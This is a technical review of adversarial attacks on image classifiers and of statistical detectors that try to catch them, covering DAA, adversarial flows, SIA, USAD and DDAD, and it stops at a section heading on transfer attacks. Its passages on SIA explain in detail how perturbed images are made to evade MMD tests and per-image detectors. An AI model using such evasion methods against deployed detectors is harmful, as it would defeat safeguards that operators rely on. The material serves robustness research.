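A certificate for cross-entropy also bounds the error rate. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the true label a probability of at most ½, so the loss is at least $\log2$, or 0.693. The error rate therefore can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. For a network with a clean loss of 0.2, this guarantees a worst-case error of at most 50% only if $L\varepsilon$ is no more than 0.147. At $\varepsilon=8/255$, that requires an $L$ below 4.7. The bound is valid but loose, because it can count one very bad prediction as several errors.

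A fair comparison between a certificate and an attack also requires the same $p$. Most of the Lipschitz certificates in this literature hold for $p=1$, while AutoAttack measures robustness at $p=\infty$. Part of the gap between a certified accuracy and AutoAttack's figure therefore comes from the difference between the two attackers, and a tighter certificate for $p=1$ could not remove that part. Attacks such as WDA can be run at $p=1$ to match the certificates.

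An attack may overestimate how far an image is from the nearest misclassification. A verification method can prove that no error lies within a certain radius of each image, so that radius never exceeds the true distance. Using these radii in the knapsack calculation gives a more direct certificate, a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any attack.

In the earlier example, four inputs lay at distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from an error, and the true accuracy at $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$ was 32.8%. The refined attack gave 41.2%. If a verifier can rule out errors up to 80% of each true distance, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 23.4%, so the true accuracy must lie between 23.4% and 41.2%. The verifier requires the most computation because it has to prove a radius for every image that the attacker might have enough budget to move. With a shared budget, that includes many images whose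 nearest errors are well beyond $\varepsilon$, the largest distance a per-sample certificate would need to check.

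## Does attacking inputs jointly work better than attacking them one at a time?

If every input has its own perturbation limit, no joint attack can cause more errors than a perfect search of each input separately. Real searches aren't perfect, though, and other images in the dataset might help PGD find an error it would otherwise miss.

In 2018, Zheng and colleagues introduced the distributionally adversarial attack (DAA), the first attack under this name. They argue that PGD is limited because it alters each image independently. DAA makes the change to each image depend on a batch of other images, but keeps PGD's limit on how much each image can change.

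### An objective that rewards divergence

DAA searches for an altered distribution $Q$ that maximises

$$E(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,L(x,y)+c\cdot\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The constant $c$ is positive, so the attacker gains by moving away from the original distribution $P_\theta$.

Nobody knows the true density of natural images, so Zheng and colleagues derive a substitute from the model's loss, $p_\theta(x)\propto e^{-L(x,y)}$. An image counts as probable if the model confidently predicts its label. Under this definition, random noise labelled "cat" would be very probable if the model classified it as a cat with high confidence.

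Substituting this density into the objective gives

$$E(Q)=(1+c)\,\mathbb{E}_Q\,L(x,y)-c\,H(Q)+\text{constant},$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of $Q$, a measure of how spread out it is. The divergence therefore adds more weight to the loss and a penalty for spread. Only the penalty relates the images to one another.

Zheng and colleagues chose this objective partly because it is convex in $Q$, which they expected to give a unique solution. Convexity helps when minimising a function, but DAA maximises its objective, and a convex function can have several separate maxima, as $x^2$ does at the two ends of the interval from $-1$ to $1$.

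### From a flow to a batch of images

A gradient flow treats a distribution as a cloud of points and gives each point a velocity. Together, these velocities raise the objective as fast as possible per unit of $W_2$ distance the cloud travels. Adding a little weight at a location raises the objective at some rate, and a point there moves in the direction in which that rate increases fastest. For the average loss, the rate is the loss at that location, so each point climbs its own loss gradient regardless of the other points. With the entropy term, a point's velocity also depends on the density of the cloud, and therefore on nearby points.

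In the derivation, the flow stops once the distribution as a whole has moved a fixed $W_2$ distance, so all the inputs would share one perturbation budget. The algorithm instead clips each image separately, as PGD does, so DAA changes how the attack searches for perturbations but keeps the same threat model.

The algorithm represents the cloud by a batch of $M$ test images, usually 100 to 200, called particles. It smooths them with a kernel $K(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/h)$, which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. DAA-BLOB, the more successful of two versions, applies the update

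$$x_i\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}\Big(x_i+\beta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big\{\nabla L(x_i)+\frac cM\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[K(x_i,x_j)\nabla L(x_j)+\nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big\}\Big).$$

DAA adds a share of the neighbours' gradients to each image's own gradient, with more weight on similar images. If brightening a pixel raises the loss on several similar images, DAA is more likely to brighten that pixel in this image too. The last term equals $\frac{2}{h}(x_i-x_j)K(x_i,x_j)$ and pushes images apart. Because the number of pairs grows as $M^2$, DAA splits the test set into random batches, updates each for a number of steps, then reshuffles, so an image's neighbours change during the attack.

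The repulsion in DAA's update contradicts its objective. The objective penalises spread, so the update should pull the images together, and the gradient of the KL divergence contains $-\nabla_{x_j}K$ where the published update has a plus sign. The plus sign belongs to Stein variational gradient descent, a sampling method that lowers a KL divergence and uses repulsion to stop its samples from collapsing onto one point. DAA takes its rule for the kernel's width from the same method. This part of the coupling between images therefore reduces the divergence that the attack is supposed to increase. The errors DAA finds are real, but they aren't evidence that maximising KL divergence helps.

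Setting $c=0$ removes the sum and leaves PGD. Zheng and colleagues say that DAA also reduces to PGD for a batch of one. The image's only neighbour is then itself, so the kernel is 1, its slope is 0, and the braces contain $(1+c)\nabla L(x_i)$. This has the same sign as $\nabla L(x_i)$, so DAA takes the same step as PGD, but only because it discards the size of the gradient. With $c=1.1$, the value used on MNIST, an attack that followed the raw gradient would take steps 2.1 times as long as PGD's.

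For larger batches, the coupling is usually weak. Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to the squared median distance between images divided by $\log M$, so the kernel equals $1/M$ at the median distance. With $M=200$ and $c=1.1$, the gradient of a neighbour at that distance gets a weight of 0.00003. Even 199 such neighbours with identical gradients would add only about half a per cent to the image's own gradient. A neighbour at half the median distance gets about 53 times as much weight, but few neighbours may be that close.

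A tiny term can still affect the update because the update uses only the signs of the gradient. If the model is nearly certain of an image's label, the image's own gradient almost vanishes, and the neighbours can determine the direction of the step.

### The reported gains

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adversarially trained a network with PGD and invited researchers to attack it in *mnist challenge*. They kept its weights secret until October 2017, then opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. People still call the network the "secret" model, but DAA attacked it with full access.

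Zheng and colleagues compared DAA with PGD and with Momentum PGD, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. They also attacked a CIFAR-10 network from the same laboratory and a network of their own for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for attacks on cross-entropy:

| Data and limit per colour value | Search | PGD | Momentum PGD | DAA-BLOB |
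|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 200 steps, 50 random starts | 89.49 | 89.29 | 88.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 100 steps, 10 random starts | 68.54 | 69.72 | 65.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100 steps, one run | 45.09 | 45.86 | 44.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 100 steps, one run | 14.59 | 17.73 | 14.43 |

When an attack is run from several starting points, an image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails. Out of 10,000 images, DAA causes 70 more misclassifications than PGD on MNIST, 284 more on Fashion-MNIST, and 11 more on CIFAR-10 at the smaller perturbation limit. With a loss based on the margin between the true label and the closest wrong label, DAA does slightly worse than PGD on CIFAR-10 at that limit, leaving 46.30% of images correctly classified compared with 46.27% for PGD.

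Random restarts reduce DAA's advantage over PGD. In single runs, model accuracy was about 92.5% on MNIST and 71.5% on Fashion-MNIST under PGD, compared with about 90.5% and 67.6% under DAA. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.7 on MNIST with 50 starts, and from 3.9 to 2.8 on Fashion-MNIST with ten. Restarting lets PGD find some of the errors that DAA finds with the help of neighbouring images.

DAA also cut an ImageNet network's accuracy to 16.43% with a perturbation limit of 2/255, while FGSM from a random start left it at about 70%. DAA took 50 steps to FGSM's one, so we can't tell from this comparison what the coupling contributed.

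### Why was there almost no gain on CIFAR-10?

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that CIFAR-10 photographs are too complex and sparse for a sample of test images to represent their distribution well. They cite a study in which CIFAR-10 classifiers did worse on newly collected photographs. But lower accuracy on new photographs is weak evidence about whether neighbouring images can guide an attack.

The kernel gives the conjecture better support. If nearly all photographs are about equally far apart, nearly every neighbour has a kernel value close to $1/M$, so the update is almost the same as PGD's. A larger batch might not help, because the kernel value at the median distance shrinks as $M$ grows.

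The shape of the loss surface could also explain DAA's pattern of results, without any role for the data distribution. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, compared gradients at random points around test images. CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness behaved almost linearly there, but the Madry laboratory's MNIST network didn't. Searches from different points mostly end in much the same place on a smooth loss surface, but on an uneven one they end in different places, so almost anything that varies the search may find new errors. This would also explain why restarts give some of the same benefit on MNIST.

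PGD had missed some errors on CIFAR-10, which left room for DAA to improve on it. *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists the accuracy of its secret CIFAR-10 model as 44.71% under DAA and 45.21% under PGD with 20 steps and ten starts. Gowal and colleagues lowered the PGD figure to 44.51% with 1,000 steps and 180 starts. With the same number of gradient computations, their MultiTargeted attack, which attacks each image separately and aims at each wrong label in turn, reached 44.05%.

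Replacing the neighbours' contribution with random noise of the same size could separate the two explanations, but Zheng and colleagues didn't run this test. If the gain on MNIST persisted with the noise, it wouldn't depend on the content of the neighbouring images.

### Later attacks on the same models

DAA took first place on the MNIST leaderboard by six images. Three months earlier, an attack on the score difference between the true label and one chosen wrong label had reached 88.85%. Several later attacks that treat each image separately did better than DAA's original version:

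| Attack on the secret MNIST model | Date | Accuracy (%) | Uses other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 starts | November 2017 | 89.62 | No |
| Score difference for a chosen label | May 2018 | 88.85 | No |
| DAA | August 2018 | 88.79 | Yes |
| DAA, several settings merged | January 2019 | 88.56 | Yes |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36 | No |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25 | No |
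| PGD with more varied starting points | February 2020 | 88.13 | No |

An adaptive version of DAA reached 88.06%, though the leaderboard gives it an invalid date, 29 February 2019. The final leader, Guided Local Attack, reached 88.00% in 2021, and Madry and colleagues stopped accepting entries the next year. Zheng and colleagues first reported 88.79% in the DAA paper's abstract, then 88.56% in the conference version. The 88.56% figure matches the leaderboard entry that merges several settings, so it isn't directly comparable with PGD's 89.49%.

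Tuning PGD closes much of the gap without coupling. Gowal and colleagues adjusted its optimiser, step size and loss, and reduced the same network's accuracy to 89.03% with 100 steps and 50 starts. That took 5,000 gradient computations per image, half of DAA's 10,000. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 starts they reduced accuracy to 88.21%, but this took 1.8 million gradient computations per image. Coupling may therefore still have been an efficient way to find adversarial examples for this network.

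DAA did much worse in an independent test on other networks. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, ran its original code on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five perturbation limits each. The networks' average accuracy was 60.67% under DAA and 46.07% under PGD, which was the stronger attack. DeepFool, an older method designed for speed, also lowered accuracy more than DAA did, to 58.81%. DAA was the best attack, or tied for best, in 8 of the 30 cases, but in its worst case it left accuracy 49 points higher than the best attack did. On a reduced version of ImageNet, average accuracy was 38.44% under DAA and 26.91% under PGD.

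PGD had some advantages in this test. Croce and Hein tuned its step size, and on the smaller datasets they gave it 100 starts and DAA 50. On the reduced ImageNet both had ten starts, and the gap was still 11.5 points. DAA had been tuned mostly on adversarially trained networks, but three of the nine networks in this test had ordinary training, so unsuitable settings may explain some of its failures. Coupling evidently doesn't make an attack reliably stronger. Where DAA did well, the most likely reason is that its search was more varied, which per-sample attacks later achieved by other means.

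### When does a flow connect the inputs?

The idea of a flow has proved more useful in theory. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, study what happens to repeated FGSM steps as the step size shrinks to zero. They prove that the steps approach a path $u(t)$ that climbs the loss as steeply as possible at a limited speed:

$$\|u'(t)\|_\infty\le 1,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}L(u(t),y)=\|\nabla_x L(u(t),y)\|_1.$$

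No colour value may change faster than one unit per unit of time, so the maximum rate at which the loss can rise is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The result also covers PGD's clipping. It holds for some sequence of shrinking step sizes, and different sequences may lead to different paths.

Their simplest example is descent on the function $x^2/2$ from $x=1$. Ordinary gradient descent slows as the slope flattens and never reaches the minimum at zero. The limited-speed path moves at speed 1, reaches zero at time 1 and stops there. An attack of this kind keeps using its perturbation budget even where the gradient is small, but it can also stop at a local maximum of the loss where the model is still correct.

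Weigand and colleagues then study the flow of a whole distribution, keeping labels fixed and measuring movement by $W_\infty$. They prove that the distribution takes a steepest path for the average loss exactly when almost every input takes a steepest path for its own loss. Running the flow for a time $\varepsilon$ enforces the budget by moving each input at most $\varepsilon$. Attacking inputs separately therefore works as well as attacking them jointly throughout the flow, provided that the goal is the average loss and each input has its own limit.

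Inputs affect one another only if the attacker changes either the goal or the budget. DAA adds a density term to the goal, while Wasserstein PGD keeps the average loss as its goal and shares one perturbation budget across all inputs.

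## Can misclassified inputs be made statistically indistinguishable from clean data?

An attacker can make misclassified images match clean ones closely enough to pass a strong statistical test on several hundred images, but the same test usually detects them when run on 2,000. Kaya and colleagues showed this in 2022 with their statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA). By then, researchers had disagreed for five years over whether adversarial images differ statistically from clean ones.

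### A test that found no difference

In 2017, Grosse and colleagues reported that a two-sample test using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) could tell adversarial images from natural ones. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner tried the test on images from a stronger attack, and it usually found no difference.

Gao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, because MMD tests had worked well on other difficult data, such as measurements from high-energy physics. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, and the test failed again. They concluded that the test was at fault, because both earlier groups had used a simple, untuned kernel and had assumed that the adversarial images were independent of one another.

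The kernel was a Gaussian, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2h^2)$, which gives every pixel the same importance. Shifting each colour value by up to 8/255 hardly changes the distances between photographs, so it hardly changes the average similarities that make up the MMD. Gao and colleagues replaced the kernel with

$$k(x,x')=\big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,s(x,x')+\epsilon_0\big]\,q(x,x').$$

Here $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the features from a trained classifier's second-to-last layer, and $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves. The constant $\epsilon_0$ lies between 0 and 1 and ensures that the pixels also contribute. Otherwise, two different sets of images with the same features would have an MMD of zero. In a ResNet-18, the gap between clean and adversarial data was largest near the output, as one would expect from attacks designed to change the output.

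The second repair was to tune the kernel. Its bandwidth $h$ sets how close two items must be to count as similar. If $h$ is tiny, almost every pair has a similarity of 0, and if it is huge, almost every pair has a similarity of 1. Either way the MMD is close to zero whatever the data. Gao and colleagues chose the bandwidths and $\epsilon_0$ to maximise the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. For $n$ images in each set, the power is roughly

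$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt n\;\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}-\frac{r}{\sqrt n\;\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ measures the sampling noise in the estimate, and $r$ fixes how large the gap must be to raise an alarm. The first term dominates when $n$ is large, so the best kernel is the one with the highest ratio of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ to $\sigma$. Doubling that ratio raises the first term as much as collecting four times as many images. A kernel tuned and tested on the same images could turn chance variation into an apparent difference, so half of the images go to tuning and the other half to the test.

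The third repair deals with dependence between images. Suppose an attacker makes four altered versions of each of 125 photographs. The resulting 500 images carry less information than 500 separate photographs, so their averages vary more from one such set to the next. The usual shuffling procedure breaks up the groups of four, so it underestimates this variation and the test raises too many false alarms. Gao and colleagues built one set this way and another by attacking the classifier's training images. On both, the ordinary test exceeded its intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

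They corrected the rate with the wild bootstrap, a method from the study of time series. Instead of shuffling images, it multiplies the terms of the MMD estimate by random numbers that change gradually along the sequence:

$$W_t=e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\xi_t .$$

Each $\xi_t$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and $l$ sets how long the correlation lasts. Images close together in the sequence get similar multipliers, so the simulated variation keeps some of the dependence between them.

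The repaired test, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), detected all six attacks better than rival tests on sets of 500 images, with each colour value changed by at most 8/255. It also worked when its features came from a different network than the one under attack. Images from standard attacks evidently differ from clean data, and the earlier test was too weak to show it.

Gao and colleagues also tried to evade their own test with an attack that raised the classification loss while lowering $\mathrm{MMD}^2/\sigma$. The test still detected the altered images, and only 61.34% of them misled the network. This experiment was a weak test of the argument that the method is secure because an attacker can't target a kernel that the defender retunes on every new set. An attack that lowered the test statistic and ignored the classification loss misled the network more often, with 89.08% of its images, which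 suggests that the joint search worked poorly.

### Joining misclassification to a match in features

SIA looks for changes $\Delta$ to a set of clean images $X_0$ that minimise

$$\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{H}\mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g,\;X_0+\Delta)\;+\;\sum_j L(x_j+\Delta_j,\;T_j),\qquad \|\Delta_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

$T_j$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants for image $j$, and $L$ is the cross-entropy for that label, so the second sum is low when the attack succeeds. $\mathrm{MMD}_i$ compares the features at the $i$th of the network's $H$ layers. The attack could change each colour value in each image by at most 0.03, slightly under 8/255.

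The guide set $X_g$ consists of natural images that the network assigns to the attacker's target labels. To get a photograph of a horse classified as a ship, the attacker must therefore move the photograph's features among those of ships. This resembles the swap of two inputs in the first section, but it takes place in the network's feature space instead of its input space.

Attacks without the first sum are easy to detect. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, SAMMD detected PGD every time with 30 altered images. It needed 40 images for an attack that limits the Euclidean length of the change to an image, and 50 for one that limits the change's total absolute size. When Kaya and colleagues added the MMD of only the second-to-last layer, SAMMD's detection rate with 100 images fell to 1%.

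### Why matching one layer fails

Tests on earlier layers of the network, up to about the 14th, still caught between 80% and 100% of the sets of images that evaded SAMMD. Conversely, an attack on the fifth layer reduced detection there to 3%, but a test at the 14th layer caught every set. Some neighbouring layers, such as the 8th and 11th, were vulnerable together, probably because they process the image at the same scale and extract similar features.

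Kaya and colleagues tested how well closeness between images at one layer of a network predicts closeness at another. At each layer, they ranked photographs of horses by their distance from each photograph of a ship, then compared the rankings across layers. The correlation was 0.77 between layers 2 and 5, but only 0.16 between layers 2 and 14. An altered image that resembles natural ones at an early layer can therefore be an outlier at a later one.

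This also defeats the feature-level attack, an older method that makes each altered image imitate one randomly chosen natural image. The attack works well against detectors that inspect images one at a time, but it failed against tests on whole sets, even when it targeted all layers at once. Its average detection rate was 78% across the layers and 100% at the layer where it did worst.

With SIA, the attacker only needs the altered images to fit the clean distribution as a group, so each one can resemble different natural images at different layers. In one case, the network classified an altered picture of a candle as a bow tie. The picture's nearest natural neighbour was an orange at layer 7, a lampshade at layer 12 and a bow tie at layer 17.

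With all layers in the objective, 97% of the altered images reached the wrong label the attacker wanted. Tests on individual layers detected between 0% and 3% of the sets of 100 images. The results for three values of the weight $\gamma$ were:

| Weight $\gamma$ | Images that reach the attacker's label | SAMMD's detection rate with 300 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

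The test allows false alarms on up to 5% of clean sets, so a rate of 6% is close to useless.

Results were similar on two other network designs and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. SAMMD did best on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, where it detected 28% of sets of 300 images.

Adversarial training made misclassified inputs harder to disguise as clean data. On an adversarially trained network, SIA and PGD each succeeded on 42% of images at the same budget, and SAMMD detected 37% of the SIA sets and all of the PGD sets. Raising the budget to 0.07 increased SIA's success rate to 82%, but SAMMD still detected only 46% of the SIA sets.

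### Detectors that inspect one image

Most detectors judge images one at a time, since a real system may not be able to wait for a batch or assume that all its images are adversarial. Kaya and colleagues tried SIA on four of them without adapting it. The density detector flags an image whose features lie where natural ones are rare. I-Defender fits several normal distributions to the features of each class. Odds checks how the network's scores respond to added noise, and JTLA combines nearest-neighbour statistics from many layers. The table gives the share of clean images that each detector flags if its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the altered ones:

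| Detector | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% |
| Odds | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% |

Random guessing would give 95%. JTLA was already close to that under PGD, so its result adds little. The other three lost most of their effectiveness.

Without its misclassification term, SIA can be used to hide changes in the data rather than to mislead a classifier. A test on 100 images always detected when photographs of the Boeing 747 replaced photographs of the Boeing 737. After the attacker altered the 747 photographs, the test never detected the replacement, even with 300 images. The result was the same for Tiny ImageNet pictures with artificial snow added. This matters to anyone who relies on such a test to detect changes in a system's inputs.

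### Sampling from a concept

SIA alters existing photographs, while Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, generate new ones. Their attack preserves a concept, such as one particular corgi, which they represent by a distribution over pictures of it in different poses and places. It draws images from

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{vic}}(x)\;p_{\text{dis}}(x),$$

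where $p_{\text{dis}}$ is the distribution of the concept and $p_{\text{vic}}$ gives more weight to images that the victim network assigns to the attacker's label. If $p_{\text{dis}}$ is concentrated around a single photograph, this is an ordinary per-sample attack with a soft limit on distance.

A short calculation shows why a broad concept should help the attacker. Suppose $p_{\text{dis}}$ is proportional to $\exp(-\beta D(x,\mu))$, where $D$ is the distance from a central image $\mu$ and a smaller $\beta$ means a wider spread. Then

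$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{vic}}\,\|\,p_{\text{dis}})=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{vic}}}D(x,\mu)-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}D(x,\mu).$$

The right-hand side is positive when the images that mislead the network lie farther from $\mu$ on average than pictures of the concept do. In that case, widening the concept lowers the divergence. Zhang and colleagues expect the greater overlap to give more successful attacks and better pictures.

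Whether a wider distribution still depicts the same corgi depends on the generative model, and the formula doesn't guarantee it. The attack also doesn't try to match the clean dataset. Its distribution covers one concept, and multiplying by $p_{\text{vic}}$ shifts the samples towards images that mislead the network. Even if each picture looks natural, the set could differ from ordinary pictures of the dog, much as the feature-level attack's images passed individually but failed as a set.

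### A test for spread and sensitivity

Defenders have since looked for statistics that need fewer images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that an MMD test on a classifier's features detected 91% of adversarial sets of 100 images, but only 59% of sets of 20. They argue that MMD mostly reflects the centre of the features and is less sensitive to their spread.

Their first statistic, the variance discrepancy, compares the spread of the clean images with that of the altered ones. It equals $(a-b)^2$, where $a$ is the average similarity between two clean images and $b$ is the average similarity between two altered ones, both measured with a Gaussian kernel on the features. Unlike MMD, it leaves out the similarity between clean and altered images.

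In their experiments, the MMD values of clean and adversarial batches largely overlapped, while the spreads separated clearly.

But the MMD limits how much the spreads can differ. It is the distance between two average vectors of lengths $\sqrt a$ and $\sqrt b$, neither longer than 1, so $|a-b|$ can't exceed twice the MMD. An attacker who matched the clean data perfectly under MMD would therefore also match its spread, at least for the same features and kernel. The new statistic's advantage comes from finite samples and imperfect matches.

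The second statistic measures sensitivity to noise. The detector adds random noise to each image several times and records in a covariance matrix how the image's features vary together. It then uses MMD to compare the two collections of matrices. Adversarial images tend to lie near a decision boundary, so their features should react to noise differently from those of clean images.

USAD combines both statistics and weights them by how they vary on clean data. Detection rates below are for CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 4/255 per colour value. In the last three rows, the attacker also tries to minimise the statistic in question:

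| Statistic and attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD, PGD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| Spread, PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity, PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| USAD, PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread, adaptive attack | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Sensitivity, adaptive attack | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD, adaptive attack | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The spread alone detects attacks very well when the attacker ignores it, but poorly when the attacker takes it into account. Combining it with sensitivity makes evasion much harder, but the combined test, USAD, detects fewer altered batches than the spread alone when most of the images are clean. With 10 altered images among 50, USAD detected 35.0% of the batches, compared with 77.8% for the spread alone and 5.2% for SAMMD.

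Zhou and colleagues drew on SIA for their adaptive attack, but the attack minimises their own statistics instead of matching every layer. Gao and colleagues had also reported that SAMMD withstood an adaptive attack, and SIA overcame SAMMD a year later. USAD's results are better, but they also rest on the failure of one attack that the defenders built themselves.

A permutation test limits false alarms only for clean data from the reference distribution. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can also alter the spread of the features, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test may flag such a change.

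### When the threshold makes a detector look robust

A detector can also appear to resist an attack because it is miscalibrated and flags nearly everything. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reports a case of this in a study of images changed so heavily that people can't recognise them, although the network still labels them correctly. These inputs are not misclassified, but the same calibration error could affect any detector that learns what clean data look like.

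The detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from a class average, relative to the normal spread in each direction. They flagged every altered image until the attacker added this distance to the attack's objective. Detection then fell to 0%, and at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded. One detector, which estimated the spread separately for each class, still seemed to work. Borji traced this to its threshold, which was set on the same images used to fit the detector. It wrongly flagged 77% of new clean images.

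The images used to fit a detector appear closer to the average than new clean images do. Suppose the features are 500 normally distributed values and the detector estimates their average and spread from 1,000 clean images. The squared distance then averages about 500 on those images and about 1,000 on new clean ones. A threshold that flags 5% of the fitting images will flag almost all of the new ones, along with almost anything an attacker produces. When Borji set the threshold on separate clean images, the attack evaded every detector of this type.

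Gao and colleagues had a similar problem in 2021, when two of the tests they compared with SAMMD raised so many false alarms on natural images that the team dropped both from the remaining experiments. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate on clean data that was not used to fit the detector.

### Does a smaller discrepancy mean fewer errors?

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, prove a theorem that seems to rule out SIA. If $R_C$ is a classifier's error rate on clean data and $R_A$ its error rate on adversarial data, then

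$$R_A\ \le\ R_C+d_1(C,A),\qquad d_1(C,A)=2\sup_B\big|\Pr_C(B)-\Pr_A(B)\big| .$$

The supremum is over all sets $B$ of possible inputs, so $d_1$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set, and it lies between 0 and 2. The theorem covers two-class problems, counts errors, and assumes that one fixed rule gives the true label of every input, clean or altered. Zhang and colleagues infer that an attacker who shrinks the discrepancy to avoid detection also limits the damage, which would help explain why statistical detectors withstand adaptive attacks.

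SIA achieved both a small discrepancy and a high error rate, but its discrepancy was an MMD between features, which the theorem does not cover. The sets that $d_1$ compares include the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The probability of this set is the error rate, so $d_1$ is at least twice the rise in the error rate. An attack that raises the error rate from 6% to 97% therefore has a $d_1$ of at least 1.82, close to the maximum, however small its MMD is. This argument works for any number of classes.

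MMD can miss the difference because it compares averages of smooth features, and whether an input is misclassified is not one of them. If the network represents an altered horse the same way as a real ship, no statistic computed from that representation can separate them, even though the images themselves differ.

The swap in the first section falls outside the theorem for a different reason. Its $d_1$ is zero, but it changes which label belongs to each input, and the theorem assumes one fixed labelling rule. That assumption is reasonable for real photographs and small budgets, so SIA can't avoid the theorem this way.

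The theorem and the attack are therefore compatible. Together they imply, though neither paper emphasises it, that a highly successful attack that preserves true labels can never make altered images indistinguishable from clean ones to an ideal observer. In the example above, a detector that flagged every misclassified image would catch 97% of the altered images and wrongly flag 6% of the clean ones. A person who sees both the image and the network's answer comes close to doing this, but an automatic detector would need the true labels.

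The inference about adaptive attacks is weaker than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues switch from $d_1$ to MMD for their defence because $d_1$ is very hard to estimate from samples, but an attacker can evade an MMD test without reducing $d_1$. Lowering an upper limit on errors also doesn't necessarily reduce the errors themselves.

That defence trains a denoiser, a network that cleans up suspect images, to minimise

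$$\mathrm{MMD}(\text{clean},\ \text{denoised})+\alpha\cdot(\text{cross-entropy for the true label}).$$

This objective is nearly the same as SIA's, with the true label in place of the wrong one. Inputs can evidently match the clean distribution whether or not the model classifies them correctly, and the second term determines which happens. A denoiser trained on the first term alone could take a horse that the model misclassifies as a ship and make it look even more like a ship to the model.

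The full system sends a batch straight to the classifier if its MMD from clean data is low, and through the denoiser otherwise. On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-10, it correctly classified 94.16% of clean images and 67.53% of images under an attack on the whole system at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of that design in the comparison reached 63.38% under AutoAttack. The system needs batches of about 100 images to be stable. In mixed batches, its accuracy first drops from over 90% to about 80% because a few altered images among many clean ones don't raise the MMD enough to trigger the denoiser.

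### What "indistinguishable" depends on

Whether an attack is detected can depend on which layer's features are tested, even when the attack uses no camouflage. Kaya and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.01, and 99% of the attacks succeeded. With 100 images, the detection rate was 5% at layer 2, 100% at layers 8 and 11, and 10% at layer 17, the second-to-last layer. A defender who tested only layer 17 would have concluded that AutoAttack leaves almost no statistical trace.

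Tests can detect smaller differences when they have more images. With 2,000 SIA images, half of them used to tune the kernel, SAMMD detected 78% of the sets with a false-alarm rate of 4%. The best test on a single layer, with 1,000 images and no tuning, detected 27% with a false-alarm rate of about 8%. With only 50 images, tests of this kind detect standard attacks every time. SIA made the difference small but did not remove it, and the power formula implies that any fixed difference becomes detectable with enough data. The attacker can respond by sending fewer altered images or mixing them with clean ones. If a fifth of a batch is adversarial, the gap between the average features shrinks to a fifth of its size and $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ to a twenty-fifth.

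The choice of statistic matters less than one might expect, provided it uses the features that the attacker has matched. Kaya and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 300 clean images from 300 altered ones, then tested whether it did better than chance on new images. This test detected at most 6% of the sets, compared with 7% for MMD, so SIA had not simply exploited a weakness of MMD. Statistics based on responses to added noise may be more effective, because SIA's objective contains no term for those responses. The Odds detector uses them and still did badly, but it judges one image at a time. USAD's sensitivity statistic pools them over a batch, and it lost less of its power under adaptive attack than the spread did.

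## Do attacks built on the data distribution transfer between models?

Some of them transfer very well, but no experiment has yet shown that the data distribution is the reason.

Attackers often have no access to the target model, but they can build the attack on a different model, called the source model, and then try the altered inputs on the target. Targeted attacks transfer much less often than untargeted ones because the target model must output a particular wrong label chosen in advance, rather than any wrong label.

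The strong results of DAA and WDA in earlier sections came from white-box tests, so they are not evidence of transfer. The way WDA saves budget could even hurt transfer. It stops each image just past the source model's decision boundary, and an image that has barely crossed one model's boundary will often be on the correct side of another's.

The four methods in this section all limit the change to each input separately, but they use the data distribution differently. Two are displacement attacks on images, one is a stealth attack on text, and the last learns to imitate existing attacks.

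### Why shared data might help

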